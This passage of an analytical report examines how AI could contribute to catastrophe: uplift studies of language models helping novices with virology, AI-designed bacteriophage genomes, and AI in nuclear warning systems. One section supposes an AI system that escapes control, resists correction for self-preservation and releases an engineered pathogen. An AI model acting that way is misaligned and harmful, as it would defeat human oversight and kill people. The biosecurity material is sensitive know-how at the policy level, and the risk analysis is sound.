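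It may be impossible to tell, even afterwards, whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot. Suppose that attackers like this one have a 2% chance of success without AI and an 8% chance with it (again, these are invented figures). Then three quarters of the attacks that succeed with AI would have failed without it, but nobody could tell which ones. Doctors face the same difficulty in deciding whether smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. The figures would also vary between attackers, since an experienced virologist might learn little from a chatbot.

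In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord does not think that language models have changed the risk of engineered pandemics qualitatively. Biotechnology was already becoming accessible to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and language models speed this up. Ord's view fits the idea of a contributing cause well, because AI can raise the risk by making an old problem larger.

The case is harder to classify if the person only gives an instruction and AI agents do nearly all the rest. The aim came from the person, so it still makes sense to call this misuse and to call AI a contributing cause, but the person would have contributed almost nothing else.

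An AI warning system could contribute to a nuclear war by reporting a missile attack that is not happening, if the government launches its own missiles in response. Nobody in this case wants a catastrophe, and the leaders think they are defending their country. The war also requires an arsenal ready for use, a procedure that lets the report reach the leaders with too little checking, and a decision to believe it.

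False alarms can happen without AI. Wiblin and colleagues recount an American airman's claim that during one in 1962, a lieutenant refused to abort a missile launch and two airmen received orders to shoot him if he persisted. An AI warning system should therefore be compared with the older system it replaces, which also made mistakes. Suppose the old system had a 1% chance of starting a war by mistake over some period, and the AI system has a 0.5% chance. If the AI system then starts a war, it is natural to say that AI caused that war, even though adopting the system halved the risk. Ord's formula can be used to determine only what raised the overall probability of disaster, not what caused a particular disaster.

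AI would still be a contributing cause, though a larger one, if the state had let the machine launch the missiles without human approval. That would be extremely reckless, but a system that fires because it has misread a signal is not pursuing a catastrophe.

**A crisis made worse by fear of a rival's AI.** Suppose a nuclear state believes that AI will soon give a nuclear-armed rival a decisive military advantage. During a crisis, it acts more aggressively than it otherwise would because waiting seems dangerous, and the conflict escalates. This could happen even if neither side wanted war. Besides the fear of AI, the escalation required a serious rivalry, two nuclear arsenals and something to start the crisis.

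Oddly, the rival's AI need not work, or even exist, in this case. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that belief in an AI arms race could itself be a risk factor, because the belief could discourage cooperation and safety precautions and make conflict more likely. If the belief is false, ending the AI programme would achieve nothing unless the other side learned that it had ended and believed it.

Beliefs of this kind have influenced weapons programmes before. According to Wiblin and colleagues, a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that if Western powers wanted to outlaw such weapons, the weapons must be especially good to have. It would be strange to blame the treaty for the programme, and AI similarly seems a weaker sort of cause here than in the first two cases. It still counts under Ord's definition if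 the crisis would have been less dangerous without it. But its effect is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on what leaders believe about capabilities that both sides keep secret.

**An AI system that chooses to use a pathogen.** In the last case, an AI system has escaped human control and decides to kill people with an engineered disease because they stand in the way of its goals. The aim is the AI system's own, so AI is the independent cause. Without AI this catastrophe would not have happened, although someone else might have caused a similar one.

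An AI system acting as an independent cause would still need materials and laboratories, and perhaps people whom it had deceived or paid. RAND researchers have listed four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction, and having that objective is only one of them. The system would not need to be malicious. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning that self-preservation and more resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system might resist correction while pursuing a goal that sounded harmless.

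Some precautions would work in both the first case and the last. For example, a supplier that refused to make a dangerous genetic sequence would obstruct an AI system as well as a human attacker, at least if the system had no other source. Finding and stopping people who want to cause a pandemic would help only in the first case, while giving AI systems acceptable goals would help mainly in the last. Forecasters also have to decide whether to count the last case under AI or under pandemics, and careless ones may count it twice.

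### Are people at fault instead of AI?

One objection is that people, not AI, are at fault in most of these cases. A chatbot has no wish to start a pandemic, and officials decide how far to trust a warning system. Swoboda and colleagues examine an "Argument from Human Frailty" as one of three popular objections to AI existential risk.

The objection does not refute the claim that AI increases risk, because fault is different from cause. An attacker can deserve all the blame for a pandemic that would not have happened without a language model. In the invented example with three stages, three quarters of the risk would disappear without AI, regardless of who deserved the blame for the rest. The first of the two pathways that Swoboda and colleagues describe consists of accidents and misuse, so people who worry about AI on those grounds already take human failings into account and expect AI to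 make them more dangerous.

The objection would also apply to the fourth case. If an AI system pursued a catastrophe of its own accord, people would still have built it and failed to control it. Some of them would probably deserve a great deal of blame, but that would not mean the system was harmless.

A better version of the objection is that if the trouble lies with people, perhaps governments should concentrate on people and leave the technology alone. This has some force for the warning system. A rule that officers must confirm an attack by independent means might do more good than another year of work on the software, and it would also protect against false alarms unrelated to AI. The objection is less convincing for the lone attacker. The police would have to find one person among millions who had perhaps told nobody, whereas a few companies run the most capable language models and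 can change what those models will help with. A developer largely loses that control, however, once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

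## Do language models help untrained people misuse biology?

Much of the worry about AI and biology is that a chatbot might teach people with no laboratory training what scientists take years to learn. Sandbrink's history of failed weapons programmes suggests that lack of skill has been one of the main protections against such people. If language models can supply that skill, premise 3 is true of biology, at least for that barrier. Experiments by several research groups have so far found large gains on written tasks and small, uncertain gains in the laboratory.

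### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system over what the same person could achieve without it. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, so researchers usually compare two groups:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

The group without AI normally has the internet, because an attacker would have it too. Researchers often report the ratio of the two groups' probabilities of success instead of the difference, which can make a small change sound large. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the uplift would be fourfold, but the attacker would still almost certainly fail.

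A benchmark is a cheaper test, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions without a human user. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs such tests on the most advanced models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that models first matched its human experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. It also reported that models were up to 90% better than experts at helping to solve problems with laboratory work. However, UK AISI put the experts' score on the biology questions at only 38%, so a model could beat them and still make many mistakes.

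*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large because a high score shows only that a model has certain knowledge. A beginner might still not know what to ask for, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out a right one, and might have been able to find the same information online. The scores also don't measure whether anyone wants to do harm.

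Benchmarks were more useful when models did badly on them, because a model that could not answer basic questions was unlikely to teach anyone much. A high score removes that reassurance but does not prove that the model is dangerous. For example, Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop weapons.

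Researchers need human participants to measure uplift directly. RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024, but these tested planning and looking up information, not laboratory work. The models they used are long out of date, and the studies are mainly of historical interest.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. Seventy-six, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading large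 language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the results.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to work out which of the available supplies to use. The judges did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more favourable one later. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

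The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

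Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would finish, far more than did. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference, but better evidence against the very large effects that some people had feared.

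The other results suggest a modest benefit. The language model group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, and the language model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but this was one of many comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. The language model group also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work.

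Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that language models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, though the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The 1.4 estimate is probably the best single number from the trial, because it uses far more of the evidence than a count of the nine people who finished the core tasks. It deserves some caution, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

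Participants with language models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with language models came to think less of them, while those without grew more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task where the researchers could check this.

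Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not get answers from the models as good as those the models give on benchmarks. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may leave out an important detail, then follow a wrong answer for days because they can't tell it is wrong. The four hours of training that every participant received before the trial may not have been enough to prevent this.

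The trial left out some of the hardest parts of the problem, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. The success rates therefore probably overstate what novices could do by themselves. However, someone with more time, more practice with language models, or a newer model could gain more from AI than the participants did. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems.

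### Why written tests show a larger effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. With language models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

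For four of the eight sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may be a little unfair to them.

The language models often did better alone than the novices using them. On one of the eight sets, the leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as effectively as they could, much as Hong and colleagues suspected. Better use could therefore increase uplift even without progress in AI. Despite the models' safeguards, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dual-use relevance.

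This study is less rigorous than the Active Site trial. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online. These flaws probably can't fully explain a fourfold effect. UK AISI's own work also suggests that AI helps. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible experimental plan with AI as with the internet alone, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The laboratory finding does not yet measure uplift, which would require knowing how many novices could have succeeded without AI.

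The effect is about fourfold on written tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones.

Laboratory work takes practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. This is probably part of the explanation, but it is not enough, because a practical barrier can lower everyone's chances without reducing the ratio between success rates with and without AI. Suppose that 10% of novices can work out a correct plan using the internet, and that AI raises this to 40%. If half of the people with a correct plan can carry it out, 5% succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, so the group with AI still does four times as well.

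For the ratio to be near one, AI must have helped less with the planning, or helped mainly people who would fail in the laboratory anyway. The first seems likely. Participants had eight weeks, which gave the internet group time to find much of what a language model could have told them on the first day. The written tests also used problems with known answers, which suit language models well. In the laboratory, participants had to describe their own situation to the model, and for some tasks the models of 2025 often gave bad advice.

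Both studies can therefore be right. AI can make a beginner much better at answering hard questions in an afternoon but only slightly more likely to finish a two-month project.

### How much of the failure was due to bad advice

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published a reanalysis of the Active Site data in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to count how many people in the language model group had a workable plan for one task before the hands-on stage. They found 29, whereas the original trial data had suggested 56. Of the 29, 12 went on to succeed.

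On the original count, only 21% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, which made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 41% did. Of the 77 people in the group, 48 never had a workable plan, while 17 had one and failed in the laboratory. Lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle, but it stopped fewer people than lack of a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to mistakes by the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A trial with current models would therefore probably find more uplift than Active Site did, though nobody knows how much more. If better advice had given all 56 people a workable plan, and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 23 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate may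 be too high, since people who arrived at a good plan despite bad advice were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and might have done better in the laboratory for the same reason.

The new counts cannot provide a revised estimate of uplift, because they cover only people who had AI. If the internet group also made more planning errors than anyone realised, the comparison might hardly change. A newer model's correct answer to an old question is also far from sufficient, because a novice must still understand it, trust it over a worse one and act on it correctly for weeks.

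Only another trial could settle this. Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, so the best laboratory evidence at the end of 2026 concerns models from mid-2025. Policymakers who cite the Active Site result as reassurance are relying on evidence about models that few people would now choose to use.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) dispute the view, held by many specialists, that a lack of tacit knowledge will keep beginners from succeeding however good the advice becomes. They argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a routine procedure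 reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest forms of misuse would need only foundational skills.

They point out that many people have those skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, including high-schoolers, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home.

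Jia and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of tacit knowledge. Experts could write some of it down but seldom do, some is bodily skill, and some exists only in a team whose members know different things. A language model seems most likely to help with the first kind, since a beginner can ask it questions that textbooks don't answer. Bodily skill is harder to convey in text, which may be why the Active Site participants preferred YouTube. Knowledge held by a team is probably the hardest to replace, although a beginner who can get some help from a model with every part of a project is better off than one working alone.

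The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina puts more weight on physical laboratory work. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) reprints an article based on her conversation with another epidemiologist, Claire Dillavou. Jetelina accepts that AI can greatly speed up work such as reviewing research and designing experiments. But people gained the underlying knowledge by handling real organisms in laboratories, and she expects physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. Aum Shinrikyo's failures in the laboratory support her caution.

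The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. One core task was expected to be hard because it depended on skill that people normally learn from a mentor, yet 55.3% of novices with only the internet completed it, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

These results are consistent with each other if each skill is fairly easy to learn but a project needs all of them. For example, a beginner with an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right on the first attempt (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). Trying again would improve those odds a great deal, so much depends on how many attempts a person can make and whether they can tell which step went wrong. A language model might be most useful for finding the faulty step, the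 skill that Jia and colleagues think takes longest to learn.

The argument that basic skills are easy to acquire suggests, if anything, that AI adds little to the danger, because a barrier that is already low leaves AI little to remove. Many people already have the training, yet there have been few attacks, probably because hardly any of those people want to kill on a large scale. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers to a later article. Their case amounts to a warning against relying on inexperience for protection, which would be sound even without language models.

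### Novices and trained scientists

The public debate has mostly been about novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought AI was meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would help less skilled groups and states.

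Trained people might benefit more from AI, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and many of them already have a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has worked well for trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in their own trial. They found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI, but all their participants were close to beginners, so the trial could not have shown what AI does for a virologist.

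Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The research in all five cases also had legitimate uses. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and did not assert that anyone had intended harm. Jetelina's article goes further, introducing the same cases as examples of people trying to use AI to do harm.

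The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and the uplift limited, partly because its safeguards had confined the user to weaker models. In another, Claude drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and statistical plans, in about an hour. A trained scientist could have written it without AI, but would surely have taken much longer.

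Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the five cases showed that states of concern were doing significant dual-use research and wanted Claude's help with it, but that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" from its models.

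These cases are useful because they come from actual use rather than a test. They cannot measure uplift, because there is no comparable group of scientists working without Claude and Anthropic selected the cases from its own records as notable examples. Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude helped is also a judgement about its own product. The cases do show that some trained people with institutional backing want AI for this kind of work and have been getting some use from it.

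By 2026 Anthropic had also become less sure that its models could not help specialists do dangerous research, whereas its doubts in 2025 were about people with basic training. It says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with such research, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models, which can help with a range of complex scientific work.

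The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wants only trusted researchers to have AI tools this capable. Weber says Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and that it is imperative to keep these models from their researchers.

Denying governments access to language models might well slow their weapons programmes. But a government that employs experts already has the expertise that these models mainly supply. Faster research might make its weapons more dependable, but would not remove the fear of retaliation that has helped to restrain states. AI could make a bigger difference to a trained person working alone or in a very small group, who has the judgement to use a model well but lacks colleagues.

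Security services take this possibility seriously. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), McCallum said in the same speech, on 13 October, that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on UK AISI's expertise. MI5 may know about plots that academic researchers don't, so its concern is some evidence of a risk, but it doesn't measure how much language models help untrained people. UK AISI has cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work.

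Even a precise measure of uplift for each group would not show which adds more to the risk, because that also depends on how many of its members would attack. Suppose there were 100 willing novices, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and two willing experts, each with a 10% chance. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.1 from the novices and 0.2 from the experts. If AI raised the novices' chances by 40%, as in the trial's pooled estimate, and the experts' by 20%, it would add 0.04 expected successful attacks from each group. Apart from the 40%, these figures are invented, but they show how a smaller proportional gain among trained people could matter as much.

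This calculation also treats every attack as equally bad. An expert could probably cause a worse outbreak than a novice, and biological design tools might widen that difference.

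## AI tools that design biological material and the severity of an outbreak

AI could let more people cause an outbreak, or it could make the worst possible outbreak worse. These dangers require different evidence, though people often discuss them as one. The trials with novices used tasks that trained scientists can already do, so even a large effect would have shown only that more people could cause harm. Evidence about severity must come from the most advanced research, where AI models now generate designs for biological material that does not exist in nature.

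### Wider access and greater severity

The two dangers match a distinction Sandbrink drew in 2023. He expected language models mainly to widen access, and biological design tools mainly to raise the ceiling of harm, the worst that the most capable attacker could do.

The categories of language models and biological design tools overlap somewhat. Sandbrink pointed out that design tools could also widen access if their designs ever worked without laboratory testing. He also thought language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

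Existential risk depends more directly on severity. Suppose that N attacks succeed over a century and that each has a small chance q of ending in existential catastrophe. The risk is then roughly N × q. With two attacks and a q of one in a million, it is 2 in a million. If wider access led to ten times as many attacks, the century would be dreadful, but existential risk would still be only 20 in a million. If design tools instead raised q to one in a thousand, two attacks would carry a risk of 2 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. And if no pathogen that people can now make could cause an existential catastrophe, q is zero and wider access alone adds nothing. (The figures are invented.)

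This calculation probably understates the importance of access, because it treats attacks as independent. Several outbreaks in quick succession could overwhelm hospitals and vaccine makers, so each would do more damage than it would alone.

Sandbrink's argument that the ceiling could rise is based on evolution. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce well, and there is a hypothesis that this keeps some dangerous properties from occurring together. Someone with a good enough design tool might escape that limit. Sandbrink thought humanity might then face pathogens much worse than anything in nature, including some "capable of posing an existential threat". He considered terrorism with such a pathogen unlikely, because very few people would want it and the design would take a lot of skill, time and resources even with AI. The argument also has a gap, because even if evolution does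 prevent certain combinations, it doesn't follow that a design tool could find one that worked.

Governments have held back from biological weapons partly because the effects are hard to predict, and Sandbrink worried that AI could make the weapons more predictable and so more attractive. That would make biological warfare more likely, but it would add less to the threat to humanity as a whole, since a government would want a weapon that spared its own population. The existential danger from a state programme would come more from an accident, or from a weapon that its makers wrongly believed they could control.

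### Sixteen working viruses

The design tools of 2023 could produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. Sandbrink expected that later tools might design whole organisms, and researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute soon made partial progress towards this. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the first complete AI-generated genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They posted the work as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

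The researchers used Evo, a model that works somewhat like ChatGPT but predicts DNA instead of words. According to The New York Times (2026), Evo learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, then trained further on one well-studied bacteriophage and about 15,000 of its closest relatives. It generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers built 285 of the most promising, and 16 of these (5.6%) produced viruses that could infect bacteria and multiply.

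A low success rate is not much of an obstacle when a team can easily test many designs. If every design had an independent 5.6% chance of working, a team that built 50 would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. King and colleagues could test hundreds because the viruses were harmless to people and a working virus was easy to spot, since it left clear spots in a dish where the bacteria had died.

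Some of the 16 viruses multiplied faster than the natural virus used as their template, and a mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The researchers hope for treatments that would work where antibiotics fail. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people in the United States in an average year, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

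The researchers had less success in controlling exactly what the viruses did. In a student newspaper article, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, Igiogbe (2026) reports that 15 of the 16 viruses also infected, though more weakly, a strain of bacteria that the researchers had not specified. Igiogbe concludes that generating a working virus and engineering its precise behaviour are different challenges. An attacker who wanted a more severe disease would face both challenges.

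### How new were the viruses?

The designs were more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who took no part in the work, told The New York Times that he considered them neither radically new nor just sickly versions of existing viruses. Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?*, a newsletter article, emphasizes the differences more, noting that many of the viruses would count as new species by some standards. It also reports that designs closer to the natural template were more likely to work.

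In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, published on 3 December 2026, eukaryote (2026) makes a harsher criticism and answers "not really". The pseudonymous blogger, who has some academic background in bacteriophages, compares Evo to a language model given extra training on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. Someone gives the model the opening line of the *Rime* and asks for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. If the model produces a slightly altered *Rime*, it has shown that it can reproduce that poem, which is much less than being able to write poetry.

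This is a good objection to headlines about AI inventing viruses, but it probably goes too far if it implies that the model only reproduced sequences from its training data. A single mutation can stop a small virus from working, so changing even a few per cent of its genome without breaking it seems to require having learned something about which changes work together. King and colleagues also confirmed that one of the viruses used a protein evolutionarily distant from the template's, which a near-copy would not have contained.

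They do not seem to have replied to eukaryote yet. They did call the bacteriophages "novel" in the title of their preprint, and the title in *Science* omits the word, though that may have nothing to do with this dispute.

The dispute is harder to settle because the preprint did not compare the model with simpler ways of proposing genomes. Scientists who reviewed it on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, raised this objection, though they praised the laboratory work. AI would have added almost nothing if a simple statistical method also produced working viruses about 5% of the time, but a great deal if that method succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts. The novice trials tested for the same kind of uplift, but compared AI with the internet instead of an older method.

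Novelty is an imperfect measure of how a model could affect an outbreak's severity. The omicron variant showed how much a modest change to a known virus can matter, so a model that could only produce variations might still make a virus worse. The faster-multiplying bacteriophages were all close relatives of natural ones. eukaryote doesn't find the lack of novelty reassuring and wants researchers to stop "while we're ahead".

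### Viruses that infect people

None of the 16 viruses can infect people. The researchers also kept human viruses, and similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo's training data. The New York Times reports that, as a result, the model cannot generate genomes that would threaten humans. In a commentary quoted by Scientific American, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University call this safeguard commendable but say that other people could partly undo it. It is unclear how easily or how completely they could do so.

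The experiment shows that a model can propose a complete working genome for a very small virus when it has a close natural template. Nobody yet knows whether the success rate would be similar for other groups of viruses. The virus in the experiment has only 11 genes, scientists have studied it for nearly a century, and its host is a single cell. A virus that infects people also has to survive the immune system, and whether it causes a pandemic depends partly on how people live and travel.

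Still, the result should make a sceptic somewhat more worried. Sceptics could reasonably doubt that a model could design a whole genome, because genes interact in complicated ways and one mistake can ruin the design. That doubt no longer holds for the smallest genomes, and it is very hard to say how soon it will stop holding for larger ones. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how fast an early ability to design viruses would develop into a full one.

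CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026) quotes a warning that nobody should extend this kind of work to pathogens of people, animals or plants, because existing countermeasures might not contain the results. The concern is about severity, since the people who could do such work today are mostly experts. In Stanford University (2026), the researchers respond to safety concerns by arguing that the world needs tools like these against natural pathogens, and that developers can build safety checks into an AI model, whereas evolution has none. This is a good argument for designing bacteriophages but a weaker one for going on to human viruses, because the checks protect people only if everyone who adapts a model keeps them.

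### The National Academies' judgement

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a National Academies committee report published in March 2025, six months before the preprint, assessed what these tools add to existing capabilities. It considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

The tools could already design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, but the committee expected any damage to be local because toxins, unlike viruses, do not multiply. The tools might help make an existing pathogen more harmful by predicting a few specific features, but they lacked data and could not model all the interactions involved. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. It thought that progress on designing viruses from scratch would most increase the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

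The judgement about viruses still holds if "from scratch" means without a template, because King and colleagues had a template and thousands of its relatives. If the phrase means only that a model writes the whole genome, their bacteriophage work disproved the judgement six months after it was made. The work is stronger evidence against the claim about data, since about 15,000 related genomes were enough for one kind of bacteriophage.

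But the National Academies also noted that genetic sequences are one of the few kinds of biological data that are plentiful. Reliable data on what the sequences do are much scarcer. King and colleagues needed little of this data because their main test was whether a virus could infect bacteria and multiply. Someone trying to make a human disease more severe would need a great deal of it. On the public evidence, the committee underestimated what AI could do with a very small genome. Its more important conclusion, that AI could not design a pathogen with pandemic potential, still seems right.

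There has been little other work to test it against. In its survey, CAS, a scientific information service, counted 88 documents on designing genetic sequences, and only eight dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes.

The committee had expected its findings to become outdated. It recommended that the US government decide in advance which developments should prompt a fresh assessment, such as a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can reproduce. Whether Evo meets this test depends on how "predictably" and "novel" are interpreted. At a 5.6% success rate, a single design will probably fail, but a batch will fairly dependably include one that works. Whether the designs are novel is still disputed. Since the recommended response was only to assess the risk, it seems sensible to count the condition as met. An unnecessary assessment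 would do very little harm compared with missing a real change.

### From a design to a weapon

A proposed genome is only a computer file until someone makes the virus. The National Academies describe biological engineering as a cycle in which researchers design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. AI contributes most to the ideas and the design. It can also help researchers learn from their data, but it does not necessarily make building or testing easier.

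This limits AI's effect less if better designs reduce the number of cycles. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project takes ten cycles, each with one week of design and four weeks of building and testing, for a total of 50 weeks. If AI made the design work instantaneous, the project would still take 40 weeks. If AI's designs were also good enough to halve the number of cycles, it would take 20 weeks, and if the first design worked, it would take only four. The committee said that removing or greatly reducing the need for testing would be a significant development. It also expected automated laboratories to ease some of the physical work.

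According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, people would have to make and evaluate an AI-generated design to find out whether it was useful or whether a prediction about its safety was correct. This is a problem for regulators as well as attackers. "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Hanke asked in The New York Times, saying that there is no consensus on how to judge the danger of a virus designed with an AI model.

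Testing would be especially difficult for a pathogen meant to be worse than any natural one. King and colleagues could see whether a bacteriophage worked by looking at a dish, but no laboratory test could fully establish how a new disease would behave in a population of billions. An attacker who did not care about the outcome might skip the tests, but would then probably release something that did nothing. Of the 285 genomes that King and colleagues built, 269 failed, even though the researchers had a close template and had already discarded nearly all of the model's output.

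The shortage of data may be a less lasting obstacle. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, was trained on about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. No comparable dataset links viral genomes to the harm the viruses cause. The National Academies consider the appearance of good data the earliest sign that a new AI capability is coming. Bettelheim and Owens report experts' concern that training models on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity specialist at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose restricting access to the most sensitive data in tiers, much as laboratories restrict access to the most dangerous organisms.

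Such restrictions would help only if models needed the restricted data. Berke told Scientific American that it is unclear whether a model must learn from a particular group of viruses to reproduce one of them, or could do so from more general data. The second possibility would be much harder to guard against.

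## AI in nuclear warning, command and crisis decisions

AI could add to nuclear danger mainly by influencing decisions to use weapons that already exist. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and machines that warn of attack and carry out or withhold a nuclear strike. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke include in this system satellites, radars and communication links, as well as the analysts who sift intelligence and the crews who operate the weapons.

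A decision generally passes through five stages. Sensors detect what may be a missile launch. Analysts assess whether it is real. Advisers tell the country's leaders what seems to be happening and how they could respond. The leaders decide, and communication links transmit any order to the forces. Countries organise this differently. Britain's system serves only its nuclear-armed submarines, for example, while some of China's weapons have both nuclear and conventional roles.

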